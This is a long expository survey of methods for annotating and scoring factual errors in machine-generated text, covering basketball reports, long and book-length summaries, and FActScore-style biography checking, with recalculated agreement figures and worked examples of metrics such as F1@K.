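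Thomson and Reiter report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for the labels, close to the 0.8 that Krippendorff asks for, but this figure seems to ignore missed errors. The paper's table of disagreements shows that for 117 of the 418 errors, one of the three annotators had marked nothing. Recalculating kappa from that table gives 0.79 if these blanks are left out and about 0.58 if a blank counts as a separate label. So annotators usually agreed on the type of error when they noticed it, but they often missed errors that others had marked. Even the lower figure leaves out marks that only one annotator made, and it is calculated after the researcher's corrections.

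Each annotator earned $8 per report. With three annotators and Amazon's 20% fee, each report cost $28.80 to annotate and took about half an hour of a researcher's time. Using five annotators cost more and hardly changed the results.

*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) checked whether the listed errors were real. By then the list covered 90 reports and 1,836 errors. All three annotators had marked the same words with the same label for 1,040 of these. Four people re-examined the other 796, and at least three confirmed 95% of them. But three of the four had made the original marks, so the check partly tested whether they agreed with their own earlier judgments.

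Individual annotators found between 82% and 87% of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least 96%. The second figure is high largely because an error was normally confirmed only if at least two of the three annotators had marked it. Any pair would therefore almost always include someone who had found it. Both figures leave out errors that nobody marked, and normally those that only one annotator marked.

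### The same check on human-written reports

A better test of thoroughness came from 40 reports by human writers. The researchers expected few real mistakes in them and worried that annotators would stop paying attention, so they planted 355 errors, such as a changed number or "win" replaced by "loss". Of these, 94% were found by at least two of the three annotators. The planted errors were simple, so this doesn't show how well annotators find subtle ones.

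The annotators also found mistakes that the human writers had made. These are the average numbers per report, without the planted errors:

| Written by | Name | Number | Word | Context | Other | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 system | 6.50 | 10.33 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| 2019 system | 5.67 | 7.50 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 2020 system | 5.53 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
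| People | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.25 |

Leaving out the last column, human writers made 1.58 errors per report and the best system made 16. Thomson and Reiter wrote in 2020 that a published sports report would almost certainly need fewer than one error, a standard the human writers missed. Some of their errors were slips, such as writing 43 minutes instead of 34. Others were closer to differences of opinion, as when one writer called a team "desperate" and the annotators thought it was too early in the season to say so.

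Uncheckable claims have to be left out of the error counts because the systems and the human writers had different grounds for making them. The systems' uncheckable claims were nearly always false, because they had no data behind them. People could draw on first-hand information and knowledge of past seasons. Counting their uncheckable claims as errors would have tripled their error count to 4.83 per report.

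### Hard cases

The sentence about Isaiah Thomas is literally true, so someone who checked it alone, as in methods that split a text into separate facts, would pass it. It misleads only because the previous sentence is about a Grizzlies player, so "added" suggests that Thomas was his team-mate. Of 51 Context errors in 60 reports, 50 involved a player, typically one who seemed to be on the wrong team. These cases are fairly concrete, since a player's team is on record, but all three annotators agreed on only 7 of the 19 Context errors in the first study. For 9 of the other 12, the third annotator had marked nothing.

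Many false sentences can also be corrected in more than one way. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, when Williams had 14 and 1 and Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. The rule is to choose the correction with the fewest errors, so the annotator marks the name. The rule doesn't help when two corrections tie, as in "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points", where changing either the player or the team makes the sentence true.

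One system wrote about a "Dwyane Dragic", who does not exist, and gave him a full line of statistics. Two annotators took the sentence to be about Goran Dragic of the other team and marked seven errors. The third took it to be about Lou Williams and marked nine. The rule of choosing the reading with the fewest errors favours Goran Dragic, but there is no way to tell which player the sentence was supposed to describe, and annotators can't be expected to try every possible correction.

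Annotators also disagreed about what vague words meant. They sometimes disagreed about who "led" when one player scored 25 points but a team-mate with 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists arguably had the better game. Some thought a team's "frontcourt" has two players, and others thought three. A glossary didn't help much, since people who thought they knew a word had no reason to look it up.

The protocol also counts every error equally. Giving a player 10 rebounds instead of 9 is a small error, but 10 is the threshold for a "double-double", a mark of a good all-round game, so the report may also wrongly credit the player with one. Thomson and colleagues suggest adding a severity label, as *Scarecrow* does.

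### Other lists of errors

A list of error types designed for basketball reports may not suit translations or news summaries, and researchers have made many other lists. *A Survey of Recent Error Annotation Schemes for Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2022) found little agreement on what a scheme should look like, how many error types it should have or how detailed they should be.

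*Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) compared 15 schemes that cover content errors. The smallest had 5 error types and the largest had 45. Both were for machine translation, so the difference isn't simply due to the task.

The schemes also sort errors by different principles. Thomson and Reiter mostly label errors by the kind of word that is wrong. A scheme for summaries sorts them by whether they distort the source or add to it, and whether they are in a noun phrase or a predicate. One translation scheme records only whether an error affects comprehension or meaning, and whether it is major or minor. *Scarecrow*'s categories, which are not among the 15, mix language and factual errors with things that merely bother the reader. Error counts from different schemes therefore can't be compared.

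Huidrom and Belz propose a common scheme for tasks in which the input determines what the text should say. It divides errors of content into three groups:

- **Omission:** the text leaves out something from the input that it should express. Adding words would fix it.
- **Addition:** the text contains something that is not in the input and should not be there. Removing words would fix it.
- **Substitution:** the text tries to express something from the input but gets it wrong. Replacing words would fix it.

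Each group can contain more specific types. Annotators separately record whether the error involves a name, a number, a reversal such as a missing "not", or some other change of meaning. Other labels cover how serious the error is and how many words it affects.

Huidrom and Belz describe agreement on the three main groups as virtually complete, which seems a little overstated. They added the heading "Content Substitution" themselves, and one of the 15 schemes treats omissions and additions as a single type. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether annotators could use the new scheme.

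### One sentence under both schemes

This sentence is adapted from the sample report: "In the Grizzlies' 102–95 win over the Suns, Marc Gasol led the winners with 18 points, Isaiah Thomas added 15, and the Suns will next play the Boston Celtics." Suppose the system had the score and every player's team and points, but no information about later games. The Suns actually played the Sacramento Kings next.

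| Part of the sentence | Thomson and Reiter | Consensus scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "95" (should be 91) | Number | Substitution, number |
| "led" (Conley scored 24) | Word | Substitution, other meaning |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" (he played for the Suns) | Context | Perhaps substitution, perhaps nothing |
| "Boston Celtics" (should be Sacramento Kings) | Name | Addition, name |
| No mention of Conley's 24 points | Nothing | Omission, if the report had to name the top scorer |

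The consensus scheme separates facts the system was given but got wrong from facts it made up, which is useful to developers. Thomson and Reiter's labels don't show this difference, but they include a separate label for misleading statements. Under the consensus scheme, an annotator must instead decide whether text that only implies a false claim "expresses" it.

The schemes would also disagree if the system had written "Sacramento Kings". The claim would then be true, so Thomson and Reiter's annotators would not mark it. The consensus scheme would still count it as an addition, because the input contains no information about the next game.

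### Errors that leave no words to mark

Conley's missing 24 points are an omission, and omissions are hard to annotate by marking spans. Huidrom and Belz suggest placing an empty mark where the missing words should have been, but annotators first have to notice that something is missing, and then they may not agree on where it belongs.

Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, had annotators mark omissions on the input instead. Each input was a set of one to seven short facts, such as who produced an album. Annotators marked every part of the input that was missing from the text, then marked additions and repetitions in the text itself. In 450 texts from 15 systems, they found 289 omissions, 306 additions and 27 repetitions. The omissions, 46% of these errors, could not have been marked in the texts alone.

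The study left out substitution, so it tested only part of the consensus scheme. Its definitions of omission and addition both exclude information that is present but incorrect, so a wrong date had no obvious label. Only one person annotated each text, so there are no agreement figures.

Marking the input works when the text is supposed to include all of it. A 300-word basketball report can't include every number in the tables. Annotators have to judge separately whether it includes the important ones, because a report can be free of errors and still leave out the reason a team won.

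### Agreement on systems but not on words

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, published in August 2026, compared ways of getting language models to write texts such as weather forecasts, ice hockey reports and phone descriptions from data. Three researchers on the project marked errors in 240 texts, 60 from each of four systems. They labelled each error as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other, and did not count omissions. Krippendorff's alpha depended heavily on what was being compared:

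| What was compared | All errors | "Misleading" only |
|---|---|---|
| The label on each word | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| The number of errors in each text | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| The average number of errors per system | 0.90 | −0.07 |

The figures of 0.37 and 0.90 can both be right because annotators can mark different words and still have similar totals. Sometimes they find the same error but mark it differently. For example, if one annotator marks "5000 mAh" and another marks "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", each has counted one error.

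Missed errors can also even out. Suppose system P makes 100 errors and system Q makes 25, and each of two annotators has a 60% chance of noticing any one of them. If they miss errors independently, the expected results are:

| | Real errors | A marks | B marks | Both mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 100 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| System Q | 25 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

The two annotators together mark 84 errors for system P, but both mark only 36 of them. They still both conclude that P makes four times as many errors as Q.

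The high figure is also partly due to how different the four systems were. In the hockey reports, for instance, their averages ranged from 0.22 to 4.47 errors per text. Since a narrow range of scores lowers alpha, the same annotators would probably get a much lower figure for four systems of similar quality. The annotators were also colleagues on the same project, so they may have agreed more than strangers would.

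Averaging didn't help with misleading statements, where agreement stayed at about chance level. Averaging evens out errors that annotators miss at random, but not differences in what they consider misleading. If one annotator objects to every loose phrase and another to almost none, adding more texts makes that difference clearer.

Which level of agreement matters depends on what the marks are for. An alpha of 0.90 supports a claim that one of these systems makes fewer errors than another. The 0.37 is a concern for a developer who wants a list of words to correct or examples for training an error detector.

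### Language models as annotators

Song and colleagues found the same pattern when two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the errors. The correlation between the two models was 0.58 for words, 0.67 for texts and 0.96 for systems. GPT-5.1's average error counts also correlated with the human ones, at 0.73 to 0.94 depending on the type of text. But each of those correlations compares only four systems, and with four points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

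Earlier automatic methods had trouble with the errors that make the basketball protocol valuable. In a 2021 contest to reproduce the protocol's marks, the best fully automatic entry found 69% of the mistakes but none of the Context errors, and 76% of the mistakes it reported were real. According to Thomson and colleagues, a mixed method, in which a person checked possible errors highlighted by software, did better. It found 84% of the mistakes, and 88% of those it reported were real.

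General-purpose language models need only written instructions to mark errors. In the span-marking study from the last section, Kasner and colleagues gave six models the same guidelines as human annotators and asked the models to list each faulty stretch of text with a label and a reason. One of the tasks was to find errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. For comparison, they tested 230 crowdworkers and hired the best 50.

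On this task, the crowdworkers did not agree with each other very well, and the strongest models agreed with them to about the same degree. The overlap between o3-mini's marks and the human marks had an F1 score of 0.42 for football, 0.29 for weather and 0.15 for phones, counting only marks with the same label. Annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowdworkers. The model took 22 seconds per text and the crowdworkers took 129.

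The researchers then checked samples of the marks by hand. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks correct. For models trained to reason before answering, the figure was 56.4%. The models' and crowdworkers' percentages aren't directly comparable, because half of the models' sample came from another task, finding propaganda techniques in news. The researchers also gave rare error types the same weight as common ones when sampling the models' marks, so the models' percentages don't measure the share of all their marks that was correct.

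Some of the models' mistakes were overly strict judgments, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as reporting that the data had no wind speeds when it did. Detailed instructions helped. In a small trial, the F1 score of one model, Llama 3.3, fell from 0.20 to 0.11 without them.

Only 24% of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with a human mark of the same type, and 51% overlapped with a human mark of any type. A low agreement score therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong, since the crowdworkers may have missed the error. For the same reason, matching these crowdworkers is a modest achievement. When Thomson and colleagues checked their basketball annotators in a similar way, between 92% and 98% of each person's marks were valid. Those reports were full of obvious errors, which made the task easier, but the annotators also knew the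 sport and took about five seconds per word, while Kasner's crowdworkers took about one. Current models may do much better than those in Kasner's study, and a careful protocol like the basketball one would be a harder test for them.

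## Checking a long summary clause by clause

Thomson and Reiter's annotators could check a basketball report against tables of statistics, but annotators checking a summary of a story or a scientific article have to search thousands of words of prose. Most researchers have avoided this work. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of the long summaries. Of the 44 papers that had one, 37 had annotators judge each summary as a whole, and only six had them judge smaller pieces. Krishna and colleagues tested whether judging smaller pieces works better.

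### The same summaries judged in two ways

The study used 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories about 5,200 words long and the rest of biomedical articles about 3,100 words long. People wrote some of the summaries, and models that are now long out of date wrote the others. The study measured only faithfulness, counting a statement as an error if it contradicted the source or if the source did not state, strongly imply or logically entail it.

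Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for the stories and from 0 to 5 for the articles. For the finer method, the researchers split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks into pieces that were mostly clauses. Three annotators, different people from those who rated whole summaries, then answered yes or no for each clause: does the source support it? A summary's score is the average of these answers:

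F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of clauses, and each F on the right is 1 for a faithful clause and 0 for an unfaithful one. A summary with 18 faithful clauses out of 20 scores 0.9, or 90 points out of 100. A system's score is the average over its summaries.

This is how far the three annotators' scores for a summary typically lay apart, as a standard deviation in points out of 100:

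| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

### What the smaller spread shows

An average of many yes/no answers varies little even when the answers are random, so the smaller spread that Krishna and colleagues take as evidence of higher agreement doesn't establish it on its own. Suppose three annotators don't read the source, and each calls every clause faithful with an independent probability of 0.9. For a summary of 20 clauses, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) = 0.067, or 6.7 points. That is almost exactly the spread for stories, yet these annotators agree on individual clauses only as often as chance predicts.

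As with error totals, scores can match even when annotators disagree about every error. If one annotator rejects clauses 3 and 8 and another rejects clauses 12 and 17, both give the summary 90 points.

These examples are only illustrations, and the paper's appendix has better evidence of what happened. Fleiss' kappa for single clauses was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for articles. All three annotators gave the same answer for 82% of story clauses and 74% of article clauses, where coin-flipping would give 25%. The two story figures together imply that annotators chose one answer about 64% of the time and the other 36%. Random answers in those proportions would produce a spread of about 10.7 points over 20 clauses, well above the actual 6.8. So the annotators did agree about clauses, but the evidence for this is the kappa, not the fall in spread from 18.5 to 6.8.

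The rating scale may also have exaggerated the difference for articles. One step on a scale from 0 to 5 is worth 20 points out of 100. If two annotators give a summary 4 and the third gives it 5, the standard deviation is 9.4 points with the population formula or 11.5 with the sample formula. The reported spread was 11.8. A coarse scale can't explain the result for stories, which had a 100-point scale and the largest difference.

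To test how much the choice of annotators affected later results, Krishna and colleagues repeatedly resampled the annotators and recalculated how well several automatic metrics correlated with the human scores. For articles, the range of uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.35 with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 with clause judgments. A correlation doesn't change when all the scores move closer together in proportion, so this is stronger evidence for clause judgments than the spread in scores is. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

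Good agreement on small units doesn't show that annotators found all the errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers judge every sentence in 96 machine summaries of short stories from Reddit. Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which most researchers would accept without further checks. By these judgments, 35 of the summaries contained an error. The researchers then checked the summaries themselves and had other freelancers check them with a list of possible errors from GPT-4. After reviewing and combining the results, they counted 60 faulty summaries.

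Many of the missed errors were subtle distortions. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but in the summary one man does both. The freelancers who had GPT-4's list found the most errors, but they also accepted some of its false suggestions, so someone had to check their answers.

### Judging only half the clauses

A long summary has many clauses, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether annotators could judge only some of them. They kept a random half of the answers for each summary and compared the resulting scores with those from the full set using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of summaries that both sets of scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They report a tau of 0.89 in the abstract, which means that about 19 out of 20 pairs kept their order, and give a range of 0.78 to 0.89 for the two collections.

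That result is partly to be expected, because the half that was kept is also part of the full set. Each annotator also had a different random half. Three annotators would together have judged about 87.5% of the clauses (1 − 0.5³), so the result supports halving the number of judgments but not leaving half the summary unchecked. In the study, giving every annotator the same half was less accurate.

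The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%, close to the 41% that statistical theory predicts when a random sample is halved. For articles, annotators' scores varied more when they judged 30% of the clauses or fewer than when they rated whole summaries.

Judging only half the clauses also saves less than half the time, because annotators still have to read the source and took much longer over the first few clauses of a summary than over later ones. The method is riskier with good summaries. If only one clause in 20 is wrong, an annotator who judges a random half has a 50% chance of never checking it. Krishna and colleagues considered this risk unimportant in 2023 because the systems they tested made so many errors, but it matters more for current models.

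### When highlighted passages help

Earlier researchers had suggested highlighting the source sentences most closely related to each claim, so that annotators needn't search for them. Krishna and colleagues compared eight programs for finding such sentences. The best one, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61% of the time. They then planted errors in 50 clauses of human-written story summaries, mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses and had annotators judge all of them:

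| Highlights | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause, all clauses | Median time per clause, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlights saved annotators time on the first few clauses, when they did not yet know the story. After that, even perfect highlights saved almost no time. Highlights did not improve accuracy at any stage.

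Annotators who had also judged machine summaries said that highlights were most useful when a summary was mostly correct and copied its wording from the source. This makes sense because one passage is enough to confirm a true claim, but to reject a false one, an annotator has to be confident that nothing in the source supports it. Most of these annotators searched for keywords to check for support, and nearly all thought they had to read the whole source first.

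### A trivial slip counts as much as a fatal one

The averaging formula gives every clause the same weight. Suppose two summaries of a detective story have 20 clauses each. The first gets the colour of the detective's coat wrong, and the second names the wrong murderer. Both score 95%, though only the second is useless to a reader. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting clauses by importance, but note that importance depends on the subject and the reader.

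Yes/no answers can't express degrees either. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators could instead label a sentence as ambiguous.

Even when the average score is high, there can also be few summaries without errors. If each of 20 clauses has an independent 95% chance of being right, only about 36% of summaries will have no errors (0.95²⁰). Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, argue that users need summaries that are almost entirely correct, so measuring the share of correct sentences isn't enough. They found at least one factual error in 35% of machine summaries of research papers and 81% of machine summaries of US government reports.

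Many benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that annotators who give one verdict on the whole summary are more lenient than this rule. They had five language models score each sentence in four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which is what the strict rule requires, and with its average score. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

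The models made mistakes, and some of the differences were tiny. More direct evidence comes from sentences that all five models rejected in summaries people had called faithful. An annotator reviewed 78 such sentences and confirmed errors in 61.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people form an overall impression and accept a summary that is mostly right. But people who miss errors would produce the same pattern, because they are more likely to notice at least one error in a summary with five than in a summary with one. Either way, a "faithful" label for a whole summary is weak evidence that every sentence in it is correct.

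### Faithfulness rewards copying

A program that copies sentences from the source will rarely contradict it. In Krishna and colleagues' study, LongT5's summaries of biomedical articles scored higher for faithfulness than the scientists' own abstracts. But 87% of the pairs of neighbouring words in its summaries came from the article, compared with 54% in the human abstracts. For half of the machine summaries, the researchers stopped the models from copying any run of six words, which reduced copying to about the human level. Compared with only these summaries, the human abstracts scored highest.

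Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much a system can gain from copying alone. They divided a large set of news sentences and headlines into four groups by how many of the headline's words appeared in the sentence. They then trained the same model separately on each group, without doing anything to improve its faithfulness, and had three crowdworkers judge each output for 200 news items:

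| Training headlines | Output words found in the source | Answers of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50% | 72% |
| Second group | 61% | 80% |
| Third group | 74% | 87% |
| Most copying | 87% | 89% |

With these models as controls, a new method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it is more faithful than a control that copies equally often. One existing method, which drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised copying from 76% to 80%. A straight line between the two nearest controls gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so extra copying could account for the whole improvement. The researchers' own method reached 84.2% faithfulness with only 65% of words copied, compared with about 82% for the controls by the same calculation.

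The problem also affects comparisons with human writing, since people tend to rephrase more. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific abstracts, human summaries contained more new wording than those from any model tested. A model can therefore match or beat people on faithfulness without being better at explaining things in its own words. Copying can be useful, as when a doctor may prefer the exact wording of a trial result, but researchers who compare faithfulness should also report how much each system copied.

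### Relevance needs its own measure

Clause-by-clause checking can't detect an omission. Under the annotation guidelines of *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as faithful even if it leaves out some or all of the source's specific details. A summary of one true but trivial sentence would therefore score 100% for faithfulness.

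Koh and colleagues measured relevance separately, using the existing human-written summary of each research paper or government report as the reference. Three annotators estimated what percentage of the reference's main ideas appeared in the machine summary, and the researchers averaged their estimates. If the reference has eight main ideas and the machine summary includes six, its relevance is 75%, regardless of what else it contains. The annotators also checked every sentence for factual errors. Their agreement was moderate on both tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 for relevance and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for whether sentences were factually consistent with the source.

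The scores for relevance and factual consistency often moved in opposite directions. Some models received the whole opening of a document, while others received sentences that a program picked from throughout the document because they shared the most wording with the reference. The models given picked sentences included more of the main ideas but often made more factual errors, perhaps because sentences taken out of context are easier to misread. For the government reports, ROUGE scores correlated with relevance (up to 0.53) but not significantly with factual consistency. Tuning a system for ROUGE could therefore make its summaries more relevant without making them more accurate.

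This measure depends on a single reference, which is its weakness. Koh and colleagues argue that an author is the best person to summarize a document, but another reader might reasonably choose other main ideas, and a good summary written for that reader would score lower.

It is also not obvious that relevance should be judged in small pieces. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, which came from doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Each physician rated 150 of the answers twice, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence. Agreement depended on the quality they were judging:

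| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge correctness by the sentence and relevance by the whole answer. That advice is plausible, since a sentence that looks irrelevant may be needed to introduce the next one. But the figure of 0.90 is weak support for it. It is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would use every label equally often. The physicians rated almost every sentence correct. If they had given that label at random to 97% of sentences, they would have agreed about 94% of the time, and Randolph's kappa with three labels would have been 0.91. The rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may therefore show only that the physicians chose "correct" more often for sentences than for whole answers.

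The change of method affected the ranking more clearly. The doctors' answers came last for correctness when rated as wholes (0.78, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama) but first when rated sentence by sentence (0.99, against 0.98 and 0.93). The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians confused length with correctness when they rated whole answers. The raters may also have marked short answers down for leaving out something important, which they couldn't detect from a single sentence.

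Sentence ratings took almost twice as long as whole-answer ratings, at 460 seconds per answer against 239. Rating three sentences per answer instead of six cut the time to about the same as a whole-answer rating, and the scores still correlated above 0.8 with the full ones.

### Summaries of whole books

Paying people to read novels just to check summaries would be far too expensive, so Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The researchers chose 26 of these books, nearly all novels, with an average length of about 121,000 tokens. Most were published in 2023 or 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen other people's summaries in training.

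Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short claims that could be understood on their own. The reader labeled each claim "faithful", "unfaithful", "partial support" or "can't verify", gave a reason and quoted evidence from the book where possible. Readers could search the text but did not have to read it again. At the end they commented on the whole summary, including anything important it left out. Checking each book's summaries took about 11 hours and cost $200, for a total of $5,200.

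| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% |

The models are out of date, but the table is another example of models ranking differently on faithfulness and coverage. Mixtral had the lowest share of faithful claims, yet readers complained about omissions in its summaries less often than in GPT-4 Turbo's. Some summaries, especially Claude's, also gave the end of the book too much space and left too little for the beginning.

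Refuting half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary described tension between two characters where the book shows a man being protective of someone else. Readers found broad claims about themes hardest to document, because the evidence was the entire book.

Each book had one reader, who judged all five of its summaries, so a strict reader lowered every model's score and the comparison between models stayed fair. But this also left little evidence of how often readers agree. For two of the books, the researchers found a second person who had read them. The two readers agreed on 91.3% of 115 claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. That is respectable agreement for such difficult material, but the 115 claims are less than 4% of the total.

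Later researchers have mostly reduced the human work. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) had people check summaries of only one book, and cites the cost of *FABLES* as a reason. *LongNovel* (2026) is much larger, with 6,354 examples based on Chinese novels and chapters of English books, ranging from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Language models supplied most of the labels. For some summaries, two models scored how well the summary matched its source and a third made the final decision. For others, models inserted errors into human-written summaries, so the label was already known.

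Two people then checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, and their agreement on whether a summary contained errors was 0.902. They saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, which makes the fault easier to spot, and they judged the whole summary instead of each claim. Their agreement therefore doesn't mean that they were better judges than the *FABLES* readers.

Leaving the labels to models risks missing differences that people see. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), an LLM judge gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness, while people gave GPT-5 4.42 and another system 3.98.

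## Splitting a biography into atomic facts and checking each one

Annotators can check a summary against the document it summarizes, but when a chatbot answers from memory, researchers have to decide what counts as evidence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked models for short biographies, split each one into atomic facts and calculated the percentage that Wikipedia supports. They called this percentage FActScore. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific claims that leave little room for opinion.

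### From a biography to a score

The researchers picked 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, spread over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI to "Tell me a bio of" each person and excluded any refusals. Only PerplexityAI used a search engine.

InstructGPT then split every sentence into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the result. They split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so it was often debatable what counted as one fact. Next, freelancers with fact-checking experience, who had passed a two-hour test, compared each fact with English Wikipedia. This is how they labelled one sentence about Ylona Garcia, which lists three television shows (the facts are slightly reworded):

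| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The full name of *ASAP* is All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
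| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

The last label depends on the one before it. If Garcia never appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, the kind of programme it is doesn't matter for her biography.

The score of a text is its factual precision:

P = S / T

S is the number of supported facts and T is the total number. A model's score is the average over the biographies it did not refuse to write. As in Krishna and colleagues' clause-by-clause method, every unit has the same weight.

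Min and colleagues write that irrelevant facts should be removed from the biography, which would give the Garcia sentence 4 out of 6, or 67%. But their published scores match their label counts only if irrelevant facts stay in T, which gives 4 out of 8, or 50%. The choice makes a large difference:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
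| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Published score | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant facts (recalculated) | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

Leaving out irrelevant facts raised PerplexityAI's score the most, because it often copied search results that had nothing to do with the person. All three systems are now long out of date, but when they were tested, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three made more errors towards the end of a biography.

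The agreement figures are raw percentages for the tenth of the data that two people labelled. If both used the three labels as often as annotators did overall, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Plain mistakes accounted for 21% of the disagreements, and in most of the others both labels were defensible. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but he sold metal detectors and did not invent them. Checking one biography cost $4.

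### Short answers and the target K

Precision doesn't measure how much a text tells the reader. If Wikipedia supports 9 of the 10 facts in text A and 34 of the 40 in text B, text A scores 0.90 and text B scores 0.85, although text B contains 25 more supported facts. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less or by refusing difficult requests, since refusals don't count toward the score. Min and colleagues recommended reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts next to the score.

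A measure of recall would show how much of the relevant information a text includes. But in most cases nobody can list every claim that an ideal long answer should contain, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced the missing list with a target, K, which stands for the number of supported facts a user wants. Recall is the share of that target the text reaches, up to 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

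R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 30, text A has a recall of 9/30 = 0.30, so its score is 2 × 0.90 × 0.30 / 1.20 = 0.45. Text B has more than 30 supported facts, so its recall is 1 and its score is 2 × 0.85 × 1 / 1.85, or about 0.92. Other targets give quite different results:

| K | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

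F1@K also rewards guessing in texts that fall short of the target. Suppose text A gains 20 claims, of which only 6 are true. It now has 15 supported facts out of 30, so its precision has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, but its score at K = 30 has risen from 0.45 to 0.50. Below the target, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), where S is the number of supported facts and T is the total number of facts. An extra claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score, which is 22.5% for the original text A. Once a text reaches the target, its score depends only on precision.

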